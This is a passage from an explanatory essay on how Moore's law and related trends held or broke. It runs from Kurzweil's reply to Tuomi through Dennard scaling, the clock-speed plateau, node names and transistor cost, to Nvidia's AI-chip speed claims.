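
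### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used trends of this kind to predict human-level AI by 2029, replied to Tuomi's paper in 2003. He argued that the important measure is how much computation a dollar buys, and that this amount had grown exponentially through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. In his view, Moore's law describes only the latest part of this longer trend.

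There is a good argument for using an overall measure like this one, because engineers switch to other ways of making computers faster when one runs out. A series that follows a single method, such as adding transistors or raising the clock speed, will change slope when they switch, even if computers keep improving at a steady rate. The 486 got faster without more transistors, and an overall measure captures that gain. The argument also doesn't depend on what Moore originally said, and Tuomi accepts that any of the later versions of Moore's law could be true whatever its history.

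Quality-adjusted prices do not test Kurzweil's claim directly either. Suppose a 60 MHz computer cost $2,000 last year. This year a 100 MHz model costs $2,000 and the 60 MHz one costs $1,500. A price index falls by 25%, because the same machine is a quarter cheaper, but the price per megahertz falls by 40%, from $33 to $20. The two differ because buyers are not willing to pay in proportion to speed. A price index can therefore fall slowly while computation per dollar grows fast.

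The data show that transistor counts on ordinary microprocessors did not double every 18 months. They also show that computation per dollar grew a great deal, but not how fast. The median desktop computer cost about as much in 1999 as in 1978, before adjusting for inflation, so most of the gain per dollar in that period must have come from higher speed, which the available series measure badly. A curve that goes back to relays needs even more splices, and part of its slope depends on which task the analyst uses to compare such different machines.

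Kurzweil's list of technologies contains only four cases of a new technology replacing an old one. These are some evidence that exponential growth can outlast a single technology, but weak evidence that the next replacement will arrive in time and keep the same slope.

### A target for the factories

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established national and international roadmaps. But in the 2005 conversation in Microprocessor Report, Moore said that his first paper was not meant as a challenge to the industry, and that somebody else would have plotted the curves if he hadn't. The two accounts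 are compatible if the 1965 forecast became a tool later.

A roadmap can make its own forecast come true by giving companies a common schedule. A factory can't move to finer circuits until several suppliers have the right equipment and materials ready, and each supplier risks its money if the others are late. A shared date reduces that risk. Moore also pointed to competition. Each generation of technology makes chips cheaper and better, so a firm that falls a generation behind is left with chips that are more expensive to make and perform worse. He thought this partly explained why the pace since 1975 had been closer to 21 months than to two years, and had recently become faster still.

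Competition probably kept the pace of new chips steady before there was any roadmap. In the late 1970s, American companies tried to use their 64-kilobit memory chips to introduce techniques for the following generation, and ran into delays. Earlier, so few firms could make such a chip that these delays would have held up the whole generation. But Japanese companies had upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American firms. By 1983 they held three-quarters of the world DRAM market. A firm that missed the usual date now risked losing its market to competitors, even if it was late because it was developing better technology.

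Firms could schedule the fineness of their circuits more directly than any other quantity. Intel planned a new manufacturing process every two years, going from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 90 in 2003 and 65 in 2005. Each step cuts lengths by about 30%, which roughly halves the area of a circuit. Microprocessor Report points out that the number of transistors on Intel's chips does not necessarily double at the same pace, because designers still have to find a use for the extra transistors. The 54-month doubling on Intel's processors came in the 1990s, when the industry already had a roadmap.

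Speed and price improved steadily only in popular versions of Moore's law. Clock speeds began to rise much faster around 1994, which Tuomi thinks may reflect the demands of new software. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 12% in 1988 and by 66% in 1995. Forecasters had good reason to trust the schedule for finer circuits as long as companies kept paying for it, but that didn't justify expecting a computer's speed or price to change as regularly.

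## 1974 to 2007: Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

For about three decades, finer circuits made computers faster because smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and five colleagues explained why in a 1974 paper on very small transistors. Under their rule, known as Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's voltage along with its dimensions makes it faster, while the power used per unit of chip area stays constant. The idea had forerunners, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report by Thomas Stanley on whether scaling principles hold for this type of transistor.

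### What happens when a transistor shrinks

A transistor in a microprocessor is a switch. Voltage on a part called the gate lets current flow through a channel beneath it, and a thin insulating layer separates the two. Before a transistor can switch, current from another transistor has to charge its gate. The time this takes is roughly

delay = C × V / I

where C is the gate's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and I is the current.

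If the voltage and every length are divided by k, the gate's area falls by a factor of k² and the insulator's thickness by a factor of k. Capacitance is proportional to the area divided by the thickness, so it falls by a factor of k. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) approximates the current as the channel's width times the voltage squared, divided by the product of the channel's length and the insulator's thickness. The current therefore also falls by a factor of k. The delay falls by a factor of k × k / k = k, so the clock can run k times faster.

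Most of the power goes into switching:

power = a × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency and a is the activity, or how often the transistor switches per clock tick. Capacitance falls by a factor of k, the square of the voltage falls by k², and frequency rises by k, so each transistor uses k² times less power. But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per unit area stays the same.

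Each generation usually cuts lengths by 30%, so k is about 1.4 and k² about 2. The result depends on how engineers set the voltage and clock speed.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | same | same |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
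| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit of area | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If voltage stays fixed and clock speed keeps rising, power density grows almost 30-fold in five generations. If clock speed stays fixed too, power density still grows about fivefold, which is a lot of extra heat to remove from the same area.

### Clock speeds outran the transistors

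Chipmakers did not follow the rule closely even in its best years. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that they kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they were also switching from the older nMOS circuits to CMOS circuits, which ran a processor on roughly a tenth of the power. Voltage started to fall in step with transistor size only after they had used up this saving.

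Clock speeds then doubled with every generation, although transistors were speeding up much less. Designers made up the difference largely by pipelining, which splits each instruction into steps and works on several instructions at once. Shorter steps allow a faster clock, but each instruction needs more clock cycles to finish, so performance rises by less than the clock speed. Power density rose 30-fold, even though voltage was roughly following Dennard's rule.

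Clock speed therefore doubled each generation for two reasons. If transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, as the rule predicts, shorter steps and other design changes contributed the other 1.4. This second source of growth was bound to run out, because a step has to be long enough for the circuit to do some work. The industry's roadmap came to assume a minimum clock tick of 12 times the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic circuit. Clock speed had also become a worse measure of what buyers wanted, which was programs that finished sooner.

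### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage. Below that voltage it still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. This thermal energy depends on the temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor, so leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

Horowitz and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold voltage by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage power 100-fold, which implies a factor of ten for every 80 millivolts. If a transistor's threshold is 400 millivolts, dividing it by 1.4 lowers it to 286 millivolts and raises the leakage current about 27-fold. The next generation's cut, to 204 millivolts, raises the current another tenfold. With the lower supply voltage and the larger number of transistors included, leakage power that began at 0.1% of the chip's switching power would reach about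 half of it in two generations.

Lowering the supply voltage alone doesn't help much, since a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. With the threshold fixed, engineers can only trade speed against energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a simple circuit on a 90-nanometre process. Each further gain in performance required about ten times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.7 volts, though the best threshold was nearly the same at both voltages.

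Designers could still reduce the supply voltage by lowering the threshold voltage, and for a while they did, because the saving was worth some extra leakage. The best compromise has leakage at about 30% of switching power. Once chips were near that level, lowering the threshold further offered little gain. Dennard co-wrote a 2006 paper that placed high-performance chips at this point by the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts.

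A second kind of leakage came from the insulator under the gate, which lets current through when it is less than about seven atoms thick. Engineers solved this in 2007 by redesigning the gate with insulators such as hafnium oxide, which can be thicker for the same electrical effect. Transistors kept shrinking, but the threshold problem had no comparable fix.

The Shape of Code fitted two curves to the energy transistors need to switch, by year. This energy first fell at a continuous rate of 0.52 a year and later at 0.22, so the halving time lengthened from 16 months to 38. These rates agree fairly well with the theory. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Under Dennard scaling, capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so switching energy falls by a factor of 1.4³, or 2.7. With a new generation every two years, that is a continuous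 rate of 0.50 a year. If voltage stays fixed, only capacitance falls, and the rate is 0.17. The measured 0.22 suggests that voltage was still falling, but slowly.

### Forecasts of 10 gigahertz and beyond

Forecasters had at first underestimated clock speeds. In 1989 Intel extrapolated two decades of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. The transistor count was close, but the Pentium 4 went on sale in 2000 at up to 1.5 gigahertz, six times the predicted speed. This gave forecasters some reason to project faster growth the next time.

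By the early 2000s, many people expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, forecast 10 within five years and reported that clock speeds were doubling every three years. At that rate, 3 gigahertz would become 9.5 in five years, so the forecast matched the extended trend line almost exactly.

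Intel had similar hopes for its own desktop chips. AnandTech's *The answer lies in history* covered what the company said its processors would make possible by 2005. A decade later, a reader complained in the comments that the only chip even close to 10 gigahertz was an AMD model at 5. Another replied that an IBM mainframe processor ran at 5.5 gigahertz.

Intel had planned to keep raising clock speeds with successors to the Pentium 4, whose long pipeline allowed high clock speeds. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the next design in that line, and turned to chips with two processors. That October it gave up on a 4-gigahertz version of the Pentium 4, leaving its fastest desktop chip at 3.8 gigahertz.

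The industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was slower to change. Design & Reuse reported the 1999 edition's clock speeds, and slides by Kahng (2002) reproduce those from the 2001 edition. The later figures come from the 2005 and 2007 editions of the ITRS *Executive Summary*.

| Roadmap edition | Clock in 2001 | In 2005 | In 2007 | In 2015 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
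| 1999 | 2.1 GHz | 4.2 GHz | | | |
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 5.2 GHz | 6.7 GHz | | |
| 2005 | | 5.2 GHz | 9.3 GHz | 33.4 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 | | | 4.7 GHz | 8.5 GHz | 12.4 GHz |

Clock speed projections in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors became more optimistic just as the trend was ending. The projection for 2007 rose by 38% between the 2001 and 2005 editions, although Intel had already cancelled Tejas, a Pentium 4 successor designed for higher clock speeds. The 2007 edition then cut the projection by about half.

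The notes to the tables explain what went wrong. The 2005 edition assumed that designers could not shorten the steps any further after 2007, so it expected clock speed to rise from then on only as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year. The 2007 edition kept that forecast for transistors but cut the growth of clock speed to about 8% a year to hold a chip's power below 200 watts. Engineers might still make faster transistors, but running a whole chip at the speed those transistors allowed would use too much power.

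The 2007 edition projected a clock speed for 2020 that was about one-sixth of the previous edition's projection. A lower starting point accounts for a factor of two and slower growth for a factor of three. The new projection was still too high, since it implied 8.5 gigahertz by 2015, when the fastest chips ran at 5 to 5.5 gigahertz. Later editions cut the growth rate again, to about 4% a year.

A reader could have found the problem in the 2005 edition's own numbers. Between 2007 and 2020 it had transistor density rising 20-fold, line widths shrinking by a factor of 4.9, voltage falling from 1.1 volts to 0.7 and clock speed rising 7.9-fold. If capacitance shrinks with line width and activity stays the same, power per unit of area rises by

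20 / 4.9 × (0.7 / 1.1)² × 7.9 ≈ 13

Yet the edition allowed a high-performance chip of constant size only 5% more power. This calculation is crude because memory takes up much of a processor and switches less often than logic, so the true gap may have been smaller. But designers still had to close most of a 13-fold gap, and lowering the clock speed was the easiest way to do it. The same calculation for the 2007 edition gives nearly a fourfold rise, which may explain why its forecast was also too high.

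The roadmap's numbers served partly as targets, which can be useful even if the industry misses them. But both editions also describe the clock figures as forecasts, and readers couldn't tell how much each figure reflected what the industry hoped for rather than what it expected.

### Engineers knew about the limit

Dennard's 1974 paper had already warned that leakage below the threshold "does not scale as desired". *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* reports that in 1995 he and two co-authors published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004, and concluded that both kinds of leakage would not be much of a problem until then. Their estimate of when leakage would become a problem was very good.

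The 1999 edition of the roadmap also included a warning about a "Red Brick Wall" that might block further scaling by 2005. The name came from the red cells that marked requirements with no known solution. The 2001 edition moved the possible date up to 2003. These warnings covered many kinds of problems, and engineers solved some of them, including the leaking insulator. A forecaster who took the wall literally would have wrongly expected transistors to stop shrinking.

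Clock speeds had also kept rising after earlier warnings about power. When nMOS chips grew too hot in the 1980s, switching to CMOS allowed the trend to continue. A leading textbook noted in 1995 that power was becoming a dominant concern again and that this time no new technology seemed likely to solve the problem soon. Its 2003 edition contained the same sentence. The warning was correct, but someone who acted on it in 1995 would have missed most of a decade of rapidly rising clock speeds.

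The physical mechanism was a better guide than the trend line to which quantity would stop improving. Leakage current limits how far voltage can be lowered, which limits how far power can be reduced, and power limits clock speed. None of these limits prevents transistors from getting smaller. It was harder to predict when clock speeds would stop rising, because that depended on how much heat manufacturers could remove and how many other ways they could find to save power.

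### What broke and what continued

Writers disagree about when the trend ended, partly because they look at different quantities. Horowitz and colleagues found that voltage stopped falling at its old pace with the 130-nanometre generation, which Intel introduced in 2001. Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff* that clock speeds have been flat since 2004, while The Shape of Code puts the end of their growth in 2007. Of the two clock-speed dates, 2004 fits Intel's desktop chips better.

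| Quantity | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 3 years | 3.8 GHz in 2004, about 5 GHz a decade later |
| Power of a high-performance chip | Rose from over 10 watts in the last nMOS chips to a roadmap limit of 167 watts in 2005 | Roadmap limit of 198 watts from 2008 onwards |
| Single-thread performance | Grew 52% a year, 1986 to 2003 | Grew 23% a year to 2011, then 12% to 2015 |
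| Transistors per logic chip | Doubled about every 2 years | Doubled every 21 to 32 months, 2004 to 2015 |

Single-thread performance is how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions. The growth rates come from John Hennessy and David Patterson's computer architecture textbook, which tracks the fastest processors on standard test programs. Their rate before 2003 is much higher than the tenfold per decade that Tuomi found in Intel's MIPS ratings, partly because they follow the best chip from any maker. They also had to join several incompatible versions of the tests, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

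Extending the 52% line from 2003 would have produced a forecast about five times too high for 2011 and 18 times too high for 2015. Performance kept growing even though clock speeds barely rose, because designers found ways to complete more instructions per clock cycle. Clock speed therefore understated progress after 2004, having overstated it while pipelines were getting longer.

The range for transistor counts comes from the choice of starting chip. In 2015 IEEE Spectrum reported that manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, though few designs came close. Reaching that level meant doubling every 21 months from the Pentium 4 of 2004, or every 32 months from the much larger Itanium 2 of the same year. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) lists a 40-fold rise in Intel's counts between 2001 and 2005, but it switches from a desktop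 processor to a server processor with a lot of on-chip memory.

On either estimate, transistor counts kept growing exponentially, so Moore's law in its 1975 form survived. But the speed of a single program stopped rising in step with them. The roadmap's 2007 revision cut the projected clock speed for 2020 by a factor of six, but left that year's density target for high-performance processors unchanged at 7,192 million transistors per square centimetre.

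### More cores instead of faster ones

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to add cores, each of which is a complete processor. In April 2005, during celebrations of the fortieth anniversary of Moore's law, Intel and AMD both announced dual-core versions of their best PC processors, as *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) noted. The 2007 roadmap added a doubling of cores every second generation to its model of future processors.

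Two cores can do the same work as one using less power. If each runs at half the original frequency, and the slower pace allows a voltage 20% lower, their combined power is 2 × 0.8² × 0.5, or 64% of the original. Horowitz and colleagues describe parallel work as a way to gain performance with almost no extra energy, apart from what is needed to distribute the data and collect the results. But they add that the application must have enough parallel work to keep the units busy.

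The computer architect Gene Amdahl had made a related point in 1967. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores and the rest has to run in sequence, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

For a program that is 90% parallel, 16 cores give a speed-up of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 16), or 6.4. Four doublings of the number of cores therefore produce less than three doublings of speed. The speed-up cannot exceed ten with any number of cores, because the sequential tenth of the program still takes as long as before.

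Amdahl's law limits problems of a fixed size more severely than computing in general, because users with more cores often take on bigger problems, in which the sequential part may be a smaller share of the work. Graphics and AI training consist mostly of calculations that can run in parallel, so they benefited far more from extra cores than word processing did. After 2005, the speed that a given number of transistors provided therefore depended heavily on the task.

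Power also limits how many cores can run at once. With voltage and frequency fixed, each generation doubles the number of transistors in a given area but reduces the power each one uses by a factor of only 1.4. Rambus quotes a corresponding estimate that energy efficiency can improve by only 40% per generation. If a chip can run all its transistors at full speed, a chip of the same size and power budget can run about 71% of them one generation later, 51% after two and 26% after four. Engineers call the part that must stay unpowered dark silicon.

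In the best-known study of the problem, published in 2011, Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined transistor forecasts with models of cores and parallel programs. They estimated that 21% of a chip of fixed size would have to be dark at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres. These shares are lower than in the simple calculation, partly because the forecasts still included some voltage cuts. The researchers projected an average speed-up of 7.9-fold for parallel programs over five generations, compared with 32-fold if speed doubled each generation.

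Designers can still use the dark area of a chip by running more of the chip at a lower clock speed, filling the space with memory that rarely switches, or adding circuits that each handle one kind of task and stay off the rest of the time. Horowitz and colleagues had already recommended specialised hardware in 2005, because it avoids much of the overhead of a general-purpose processor and can improve both speed and energy use. But such a circuit helps only with the task it was built for, so a single trend line for "computer speed" now combined tasks that were improving at very different rates.

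## 2005 to 2026: Node names, transistor cost and the speed of AI chips

Chip executives disagree about whether Moore's law is dead. Around 2022, the newsletter SemiAnalysis compared three of their answers. Philip Wong of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC thought the law was "not even sick". Pat Gelsinger expected Intel to match or beat it for a decade. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chip designer Nvidia, thought it was no longer possible.

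Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. The number of transistors per package still doubles about every two years, while transistor density takes four or five years to double. The cost of a transistor has probably stopped falling on the newest processes, yet the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

### Transistors per chip or per package

The journalist Samuel K. Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), estimates that the number of transistors per chip has grown about 15-million-fold since 1971. That is 24 doublings in 49 years, or one every 25 months, so the 1975 version of Moore's law held up well on this measure. Lengths on the chip shrank about 1,000-fold, which made room for a million times as many transistors in the same area. Larger chips and tighter layouts accounted for the remaining factor of 15.

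A die, or single piece of silicon, can't grow much larger because the machines that print circuits expose only a limited area at once. Nvidia reports 80 billion transistors for its 2022 H100 and 208 billion for the H100's 2024 successor, Blackwell. But a Blackwell GPU (graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip) consists of two full-sized dies in one package, so transistors rose 2.6-fold per package but only 1.3-fold per die. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2026), said of this count in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* that "we kind of cheated a little bit". In 2025 Huang proposed counting every die as a GPU, so a planned rack of 144 packages would be described as having 576 GPUs.

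Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuits, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that the meaning of Moore's law had already changed once and was about to change again. In what he calls Moore's Law 1.0, engineers added components to a chip. In 2.0, they made each transistor smaller and cheaper, whether or not the number per chip rose. He expected a 3.0 in which they combine logic with sensors and other parts that used to sit on separate chips. This phase has no obvious quantity to plot, and Mack warned that it would have no regular schedule, since a company that profits from adding one function can't assume that the next will be profitable.

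### How node names lost their meaning

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name, such as "5 nm", looks like a length, and node names used to be actual lengths. Chipmakers took them from the length of a transistor's gate and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. The two were roughly equal, and both shrank by about 30% per generation, so each new name meant twice the density.

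In the mid-1990s, chipmakers began to shorten gates faster than they narrowed the wiring, and the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Leakage later kept gates from shrinking, and they became longer than the node name implied. Intel's 22-nanometre process of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates, a half-pitch of 40 nanometres and 8-nanometre fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry the current. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who led the industry's roadmap, told Samuel Moore that the node number had "absolutely no meaning" by then. Intel acknowledges that the industry stopped naming nodes after physical lengths many years ago but kept choosing smaller numbers.

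The 2020 edition of the roadmap put the "5 nm" generation at 18 nanometres under the correct definition (Frazzoli, 2020, *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*). This figure is the half-pitch, which is half the 36-nanometre metal pitch the roadmap gave for those chips.

Intel's 18A process, which reached the market in 2025, shows how far node names have diverged from physical dimensions. The name stands for 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nanometres. The other figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025).

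| Dimension | Intel 3 | Intel 18A |
|---|---|---|
| Length the name suggests | 3 nm | 1.8 nm |
| Gate pitch (gate to gate) | 50 nm | 50 nm |
| Metal pitch (wire to wire) | 30 nm | 32 nm |
| Height of a dense logic cell | 210 nm | 160 nm |
| Cell height × gate pitch | 10,500 nm² | 8,000 nm² |

If the node names were lengths, density would have risen by a factor of (3 / 1.8)², or 2.8. The cell dimensions give a factor of 10,500 / 8,000, or 1.3, which matches the gain in a technical brief from Intel (2026). The spacing between gates did not change, and the wires moved slightly further apart. The gain came from shorter cells, which Intel achieved partly by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, a change that by itself adds 8 to 10% to density. Most of the gain would fall under what Gordon Moore called "cleverness" in 1975.

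### Proposals for better names

In 2017 Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, asked every chipmaker to publish its transistor density, calculated from one small circuit and one large one:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop / its area)

The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in a typical design. Bohr worked for Intel, which scored well on this measure. *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017) reports that Intel's "10 nm" process had 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre by this measure, and that Intel estimated its rivals' "10 nm" processes had about half as many. But outside firms can check such a figure by taking a chip apart.

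Gargini proposed a label made of the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of layers of transistors, so "5 nm" would become G48M36T1. He included the layers because he expected printing to reach its limit around 2029, after which chipmakers would have to stack transistors. But his label is misleading for Intel's latest step, from Intel 3 to 18A. The product of the two pitches, which should indicate the smallest possible transistor area, rose from 1,500 to 1,600 square nanometres. That implies density fell by 6%, when it actually rose by 30%.

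Wong and a group of academics wanted a number that rises with progress, partly because they thought node numbers shrinking toward zero were discouraging students. Their label lists the densities of logic, of main memory and of the connections between the two. In 2020 the best values were 260 million, 200 million and 12,000 per square millimetre. They left open how to measure logic density, which is difficult because different circuits shrink at different rates. Tom's Hardware reports that the small memory cells on TSMC's "3 nm" chips are about as dense as those on its "5 nm" chips, so a processor with a lot of built-in memory gains less from the newer node.

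Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, objected that customers also care about speed, power and cost, and that no single number can capture a node's quality. He still thought that an agreed measure, even an imperfect one, would be more useful than the existing names.

Manufacturers still use node names, and some now disclose less about their processes. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, complains that TSMC's technical paper on its 2-nanometre process gave no pitches or memory cell size. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates that process at 313 million transistors per square millimetre and Intel's 18A at 238 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Intel’s 18A found to be faster but TSMC’s N2 is denser*. By these estimates, TSMC's process is about a third denser, even though 18A's name implies a smaller size of 1.8 nanometres.

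TSMC's density figure is 3.1 times that of the 10-nanometre process Intel planned for 2017. If TechInsights and Bohr measure density in comparable ways, density doubled about every five years between 2017 and 2025. Intel's process reached volume production about two years late, and counting from then shortens the doubling time to just under four years.

### What a transistor costs

For decades the cost of making a square centimetre of finished silicon hardly changed, so transistors got cheaper as fast as they shrank. Mack attributes this to larger wafers, faster equipment and better yields. Printing machines cost 100 times as much in 2015 as 35 years earlier, but they worked 100 times as fast. Yields rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80 and 90%. That gain can't recur, since going from 80% to 100% would raise yields by only a factor of 1.25.

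In the decade before 2015, the difficulty of printing finer circuits raised the cost per unit of area by about 10% a year. The area per transistor shrank by about 25% a year. Multiplying the two gives the yearly change in the cost of a transistor:

1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825

Transistors therefore became 17.5% cheaper each year, halving in cost every 3.6 years. They would become more expensive if cost per area grew faster than density. This would happen if cost per area grew by more than 33% a year while transistor area kept shrinking by 25% a year (1 / 0.75 = 1.33), or if transistor area shrank by less than 9% a year while cost per area kept growing by 10% a year (1 / 1.10 = 0.91).

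TSMC's newest step is slower than that. Its 2-nanometre process is a little over 1.15 times as dense as the version of its 3-nanometre process from about two years earlier, so the area per transistor shrank by roughly 7% a year. Press reports say a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000, compared with less than $20,000 for the older one. At those prices a transistor would cost at least 30% more (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30). Jones doubts the $30,000 figure for large orders, but any increase in the wafer price of more than about 15% makes each transistor more expensive. These prices include TSMC's profit, though, and a manufacturer with few competitors can raise them even if its costs don't change.

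Estimates of when cost per transistor stopped falling vary. Constantin cites data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, in which the fall ended with the 28-nanometre node in 2011 and the cost has since risen. In a 2017 statement carried by eeNews Europe, Intel rejected such claims and said it could see no end to Moore's law in the next seven to nine years. *Measuring Moore's Law*, by the economist Kenneth Flamm, found that manufacturing cost per transistor had fallen by 20 to 30% a year while the pattern lasted. Flamm's 2017 slides described the law as effectively approaching its end.

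Hutcheson (2025), who had championed Moore's Law for over 40 years, writes in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that he now considers it dead as a way to cut costs, because the cost of a wafer per unit of area is rising faster than transistor density. Cost estimates depend on private models of what happens inside factories, so the exact turning point remains uncertain, though the direction of the trend at the leading edge is much less uncertain.

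Price indexes that adjust for quality can show a different trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes an index by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel in which prices of Intel's desktop processors fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, halving every 15 months. That period includes the year when transistor costs supposedly stopped falling. The two findings are compatible because the index tracks what buyers pay for performance. Better designs and lower profit margins can reduce that price even if transistors cost the same.

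Demand can also push prices up. The US price index for computers rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026, after falling at a 2.4% rate the quarter before, according to FRED's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* (2026). O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, sees the effects of AI investment in producer prices, and the Federal Reserve (2026) identifies memory as an increasingly tight constraint.

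### Huang's law

Huang's law refers to the growth in speed of Nvidia's AI chips. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, a 2020 Wall Street Journal column defined it as performance that more than doubles every two years, which implies a gain of more than 32-fold per decade. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) presented a chart with a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or about a doubling every year.

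The chart's vertical axis is labelled in trillions of 8-bit operations per second, but the first point, for a chip from 2012, counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Later points count operations on 16-bit and then 8-bit numbers, which are less precise because each is stored in fewer bits, so the quantity being tracked changes along the line.

Nvidia discloses this openly and provides its own breakdown. Dally's lecture extended it to Blackwell, which uses 4-bit numbers.

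| Source of the gain | Factor, ten years to 2023 | Share of doublings | Factor, twelve years to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 40% | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Second die | | | 2 |
| All sources | 1,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

The factor of 13 for instructions comes from dividing the 5,000 by the other factors. The lecture's transcript is inconsistent about formats, since the steps Dally lists multiply to nearly 64 instead of 32. The figure of 32 fits better because it leaves the contribution of instructions close to its 2023 value.

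Between the two versions the total grew fivefold. A smaller number format and a second die account for a factor of four, which leaves very little for improvements to the silicon. Dally also noted that going from "28 nm" to "4 nm" should have brought a sevenfold gain. The actual gain was threefold, close to the change in wire spacing, because the node numbers are "a little bit made up".

The gain from complex instructions is clearest in their energy use. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, while a single multiplication and addition uses 1.5. Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies small matrices, performing 128 operations with 110 picojoules. Including fetching and decoding, the energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold reduction with no loss of precision.

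Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The chip can do this when two of every four weights in a model are zero, and Nvidia then counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. A model without this pattern of zeros runs no faster.

### Growth at a fixed number format

Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds that AI hardware has sped up by 36% a year, measured only in 16-bit operations. That is a 22-fold gain over a decade, compared with Nvidia's 1,000-fold figure. Rahman's figure leaves out the extra gains from matrix instructions, so it understates the improvement at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit numbers and matrix instructions together give roughly a tenfold speed-up over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

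Nvidia's own specifications allow a fairer comparison. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. The A100's 16-bit speed comes from Dally's 2022 slides, hosted by the computing society ACM.

| Chip | Speed on Nvidia's chart | What the chart counts | 16-bit speed without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 16-bit | 21 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16-bit, matrix instructions | 125 |
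| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparse | 312 |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 1,000 |

From the P100 to the H100, speed rises 189-fold on the chart and 47-fold at a fixed format. The difference arises entirely between the V100 and the A100, where speed rises tenfold on the chart and 2.5-fold at the fixed format. From the A100 to the H100, both columns rise 3.2-fold, so the chart's figure remains four times the fixed-format one. A trend fitted to those two chips alone would have the right slope in either column.

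### When fewer bits are a real gain

Dally first defends low precision on the grounds that shorter numbers take less work to multiply. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 should therefore cut it to about a sixteenth, and his energy figures roughly match: multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move around the chip.

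This helps only if the model still works. Nvidia limits the loss of accuracy by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and by clipping rare extreme values, so that the few available levels cover the range where most of the numbers lie. Dally reports negligible loss of accuracy for a language model on a 4-bit test chip. Nvidia has an interest in that result, but Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to lower-precision formats as new hardware supports them, which they would be unlikely to do if their models became much worse.

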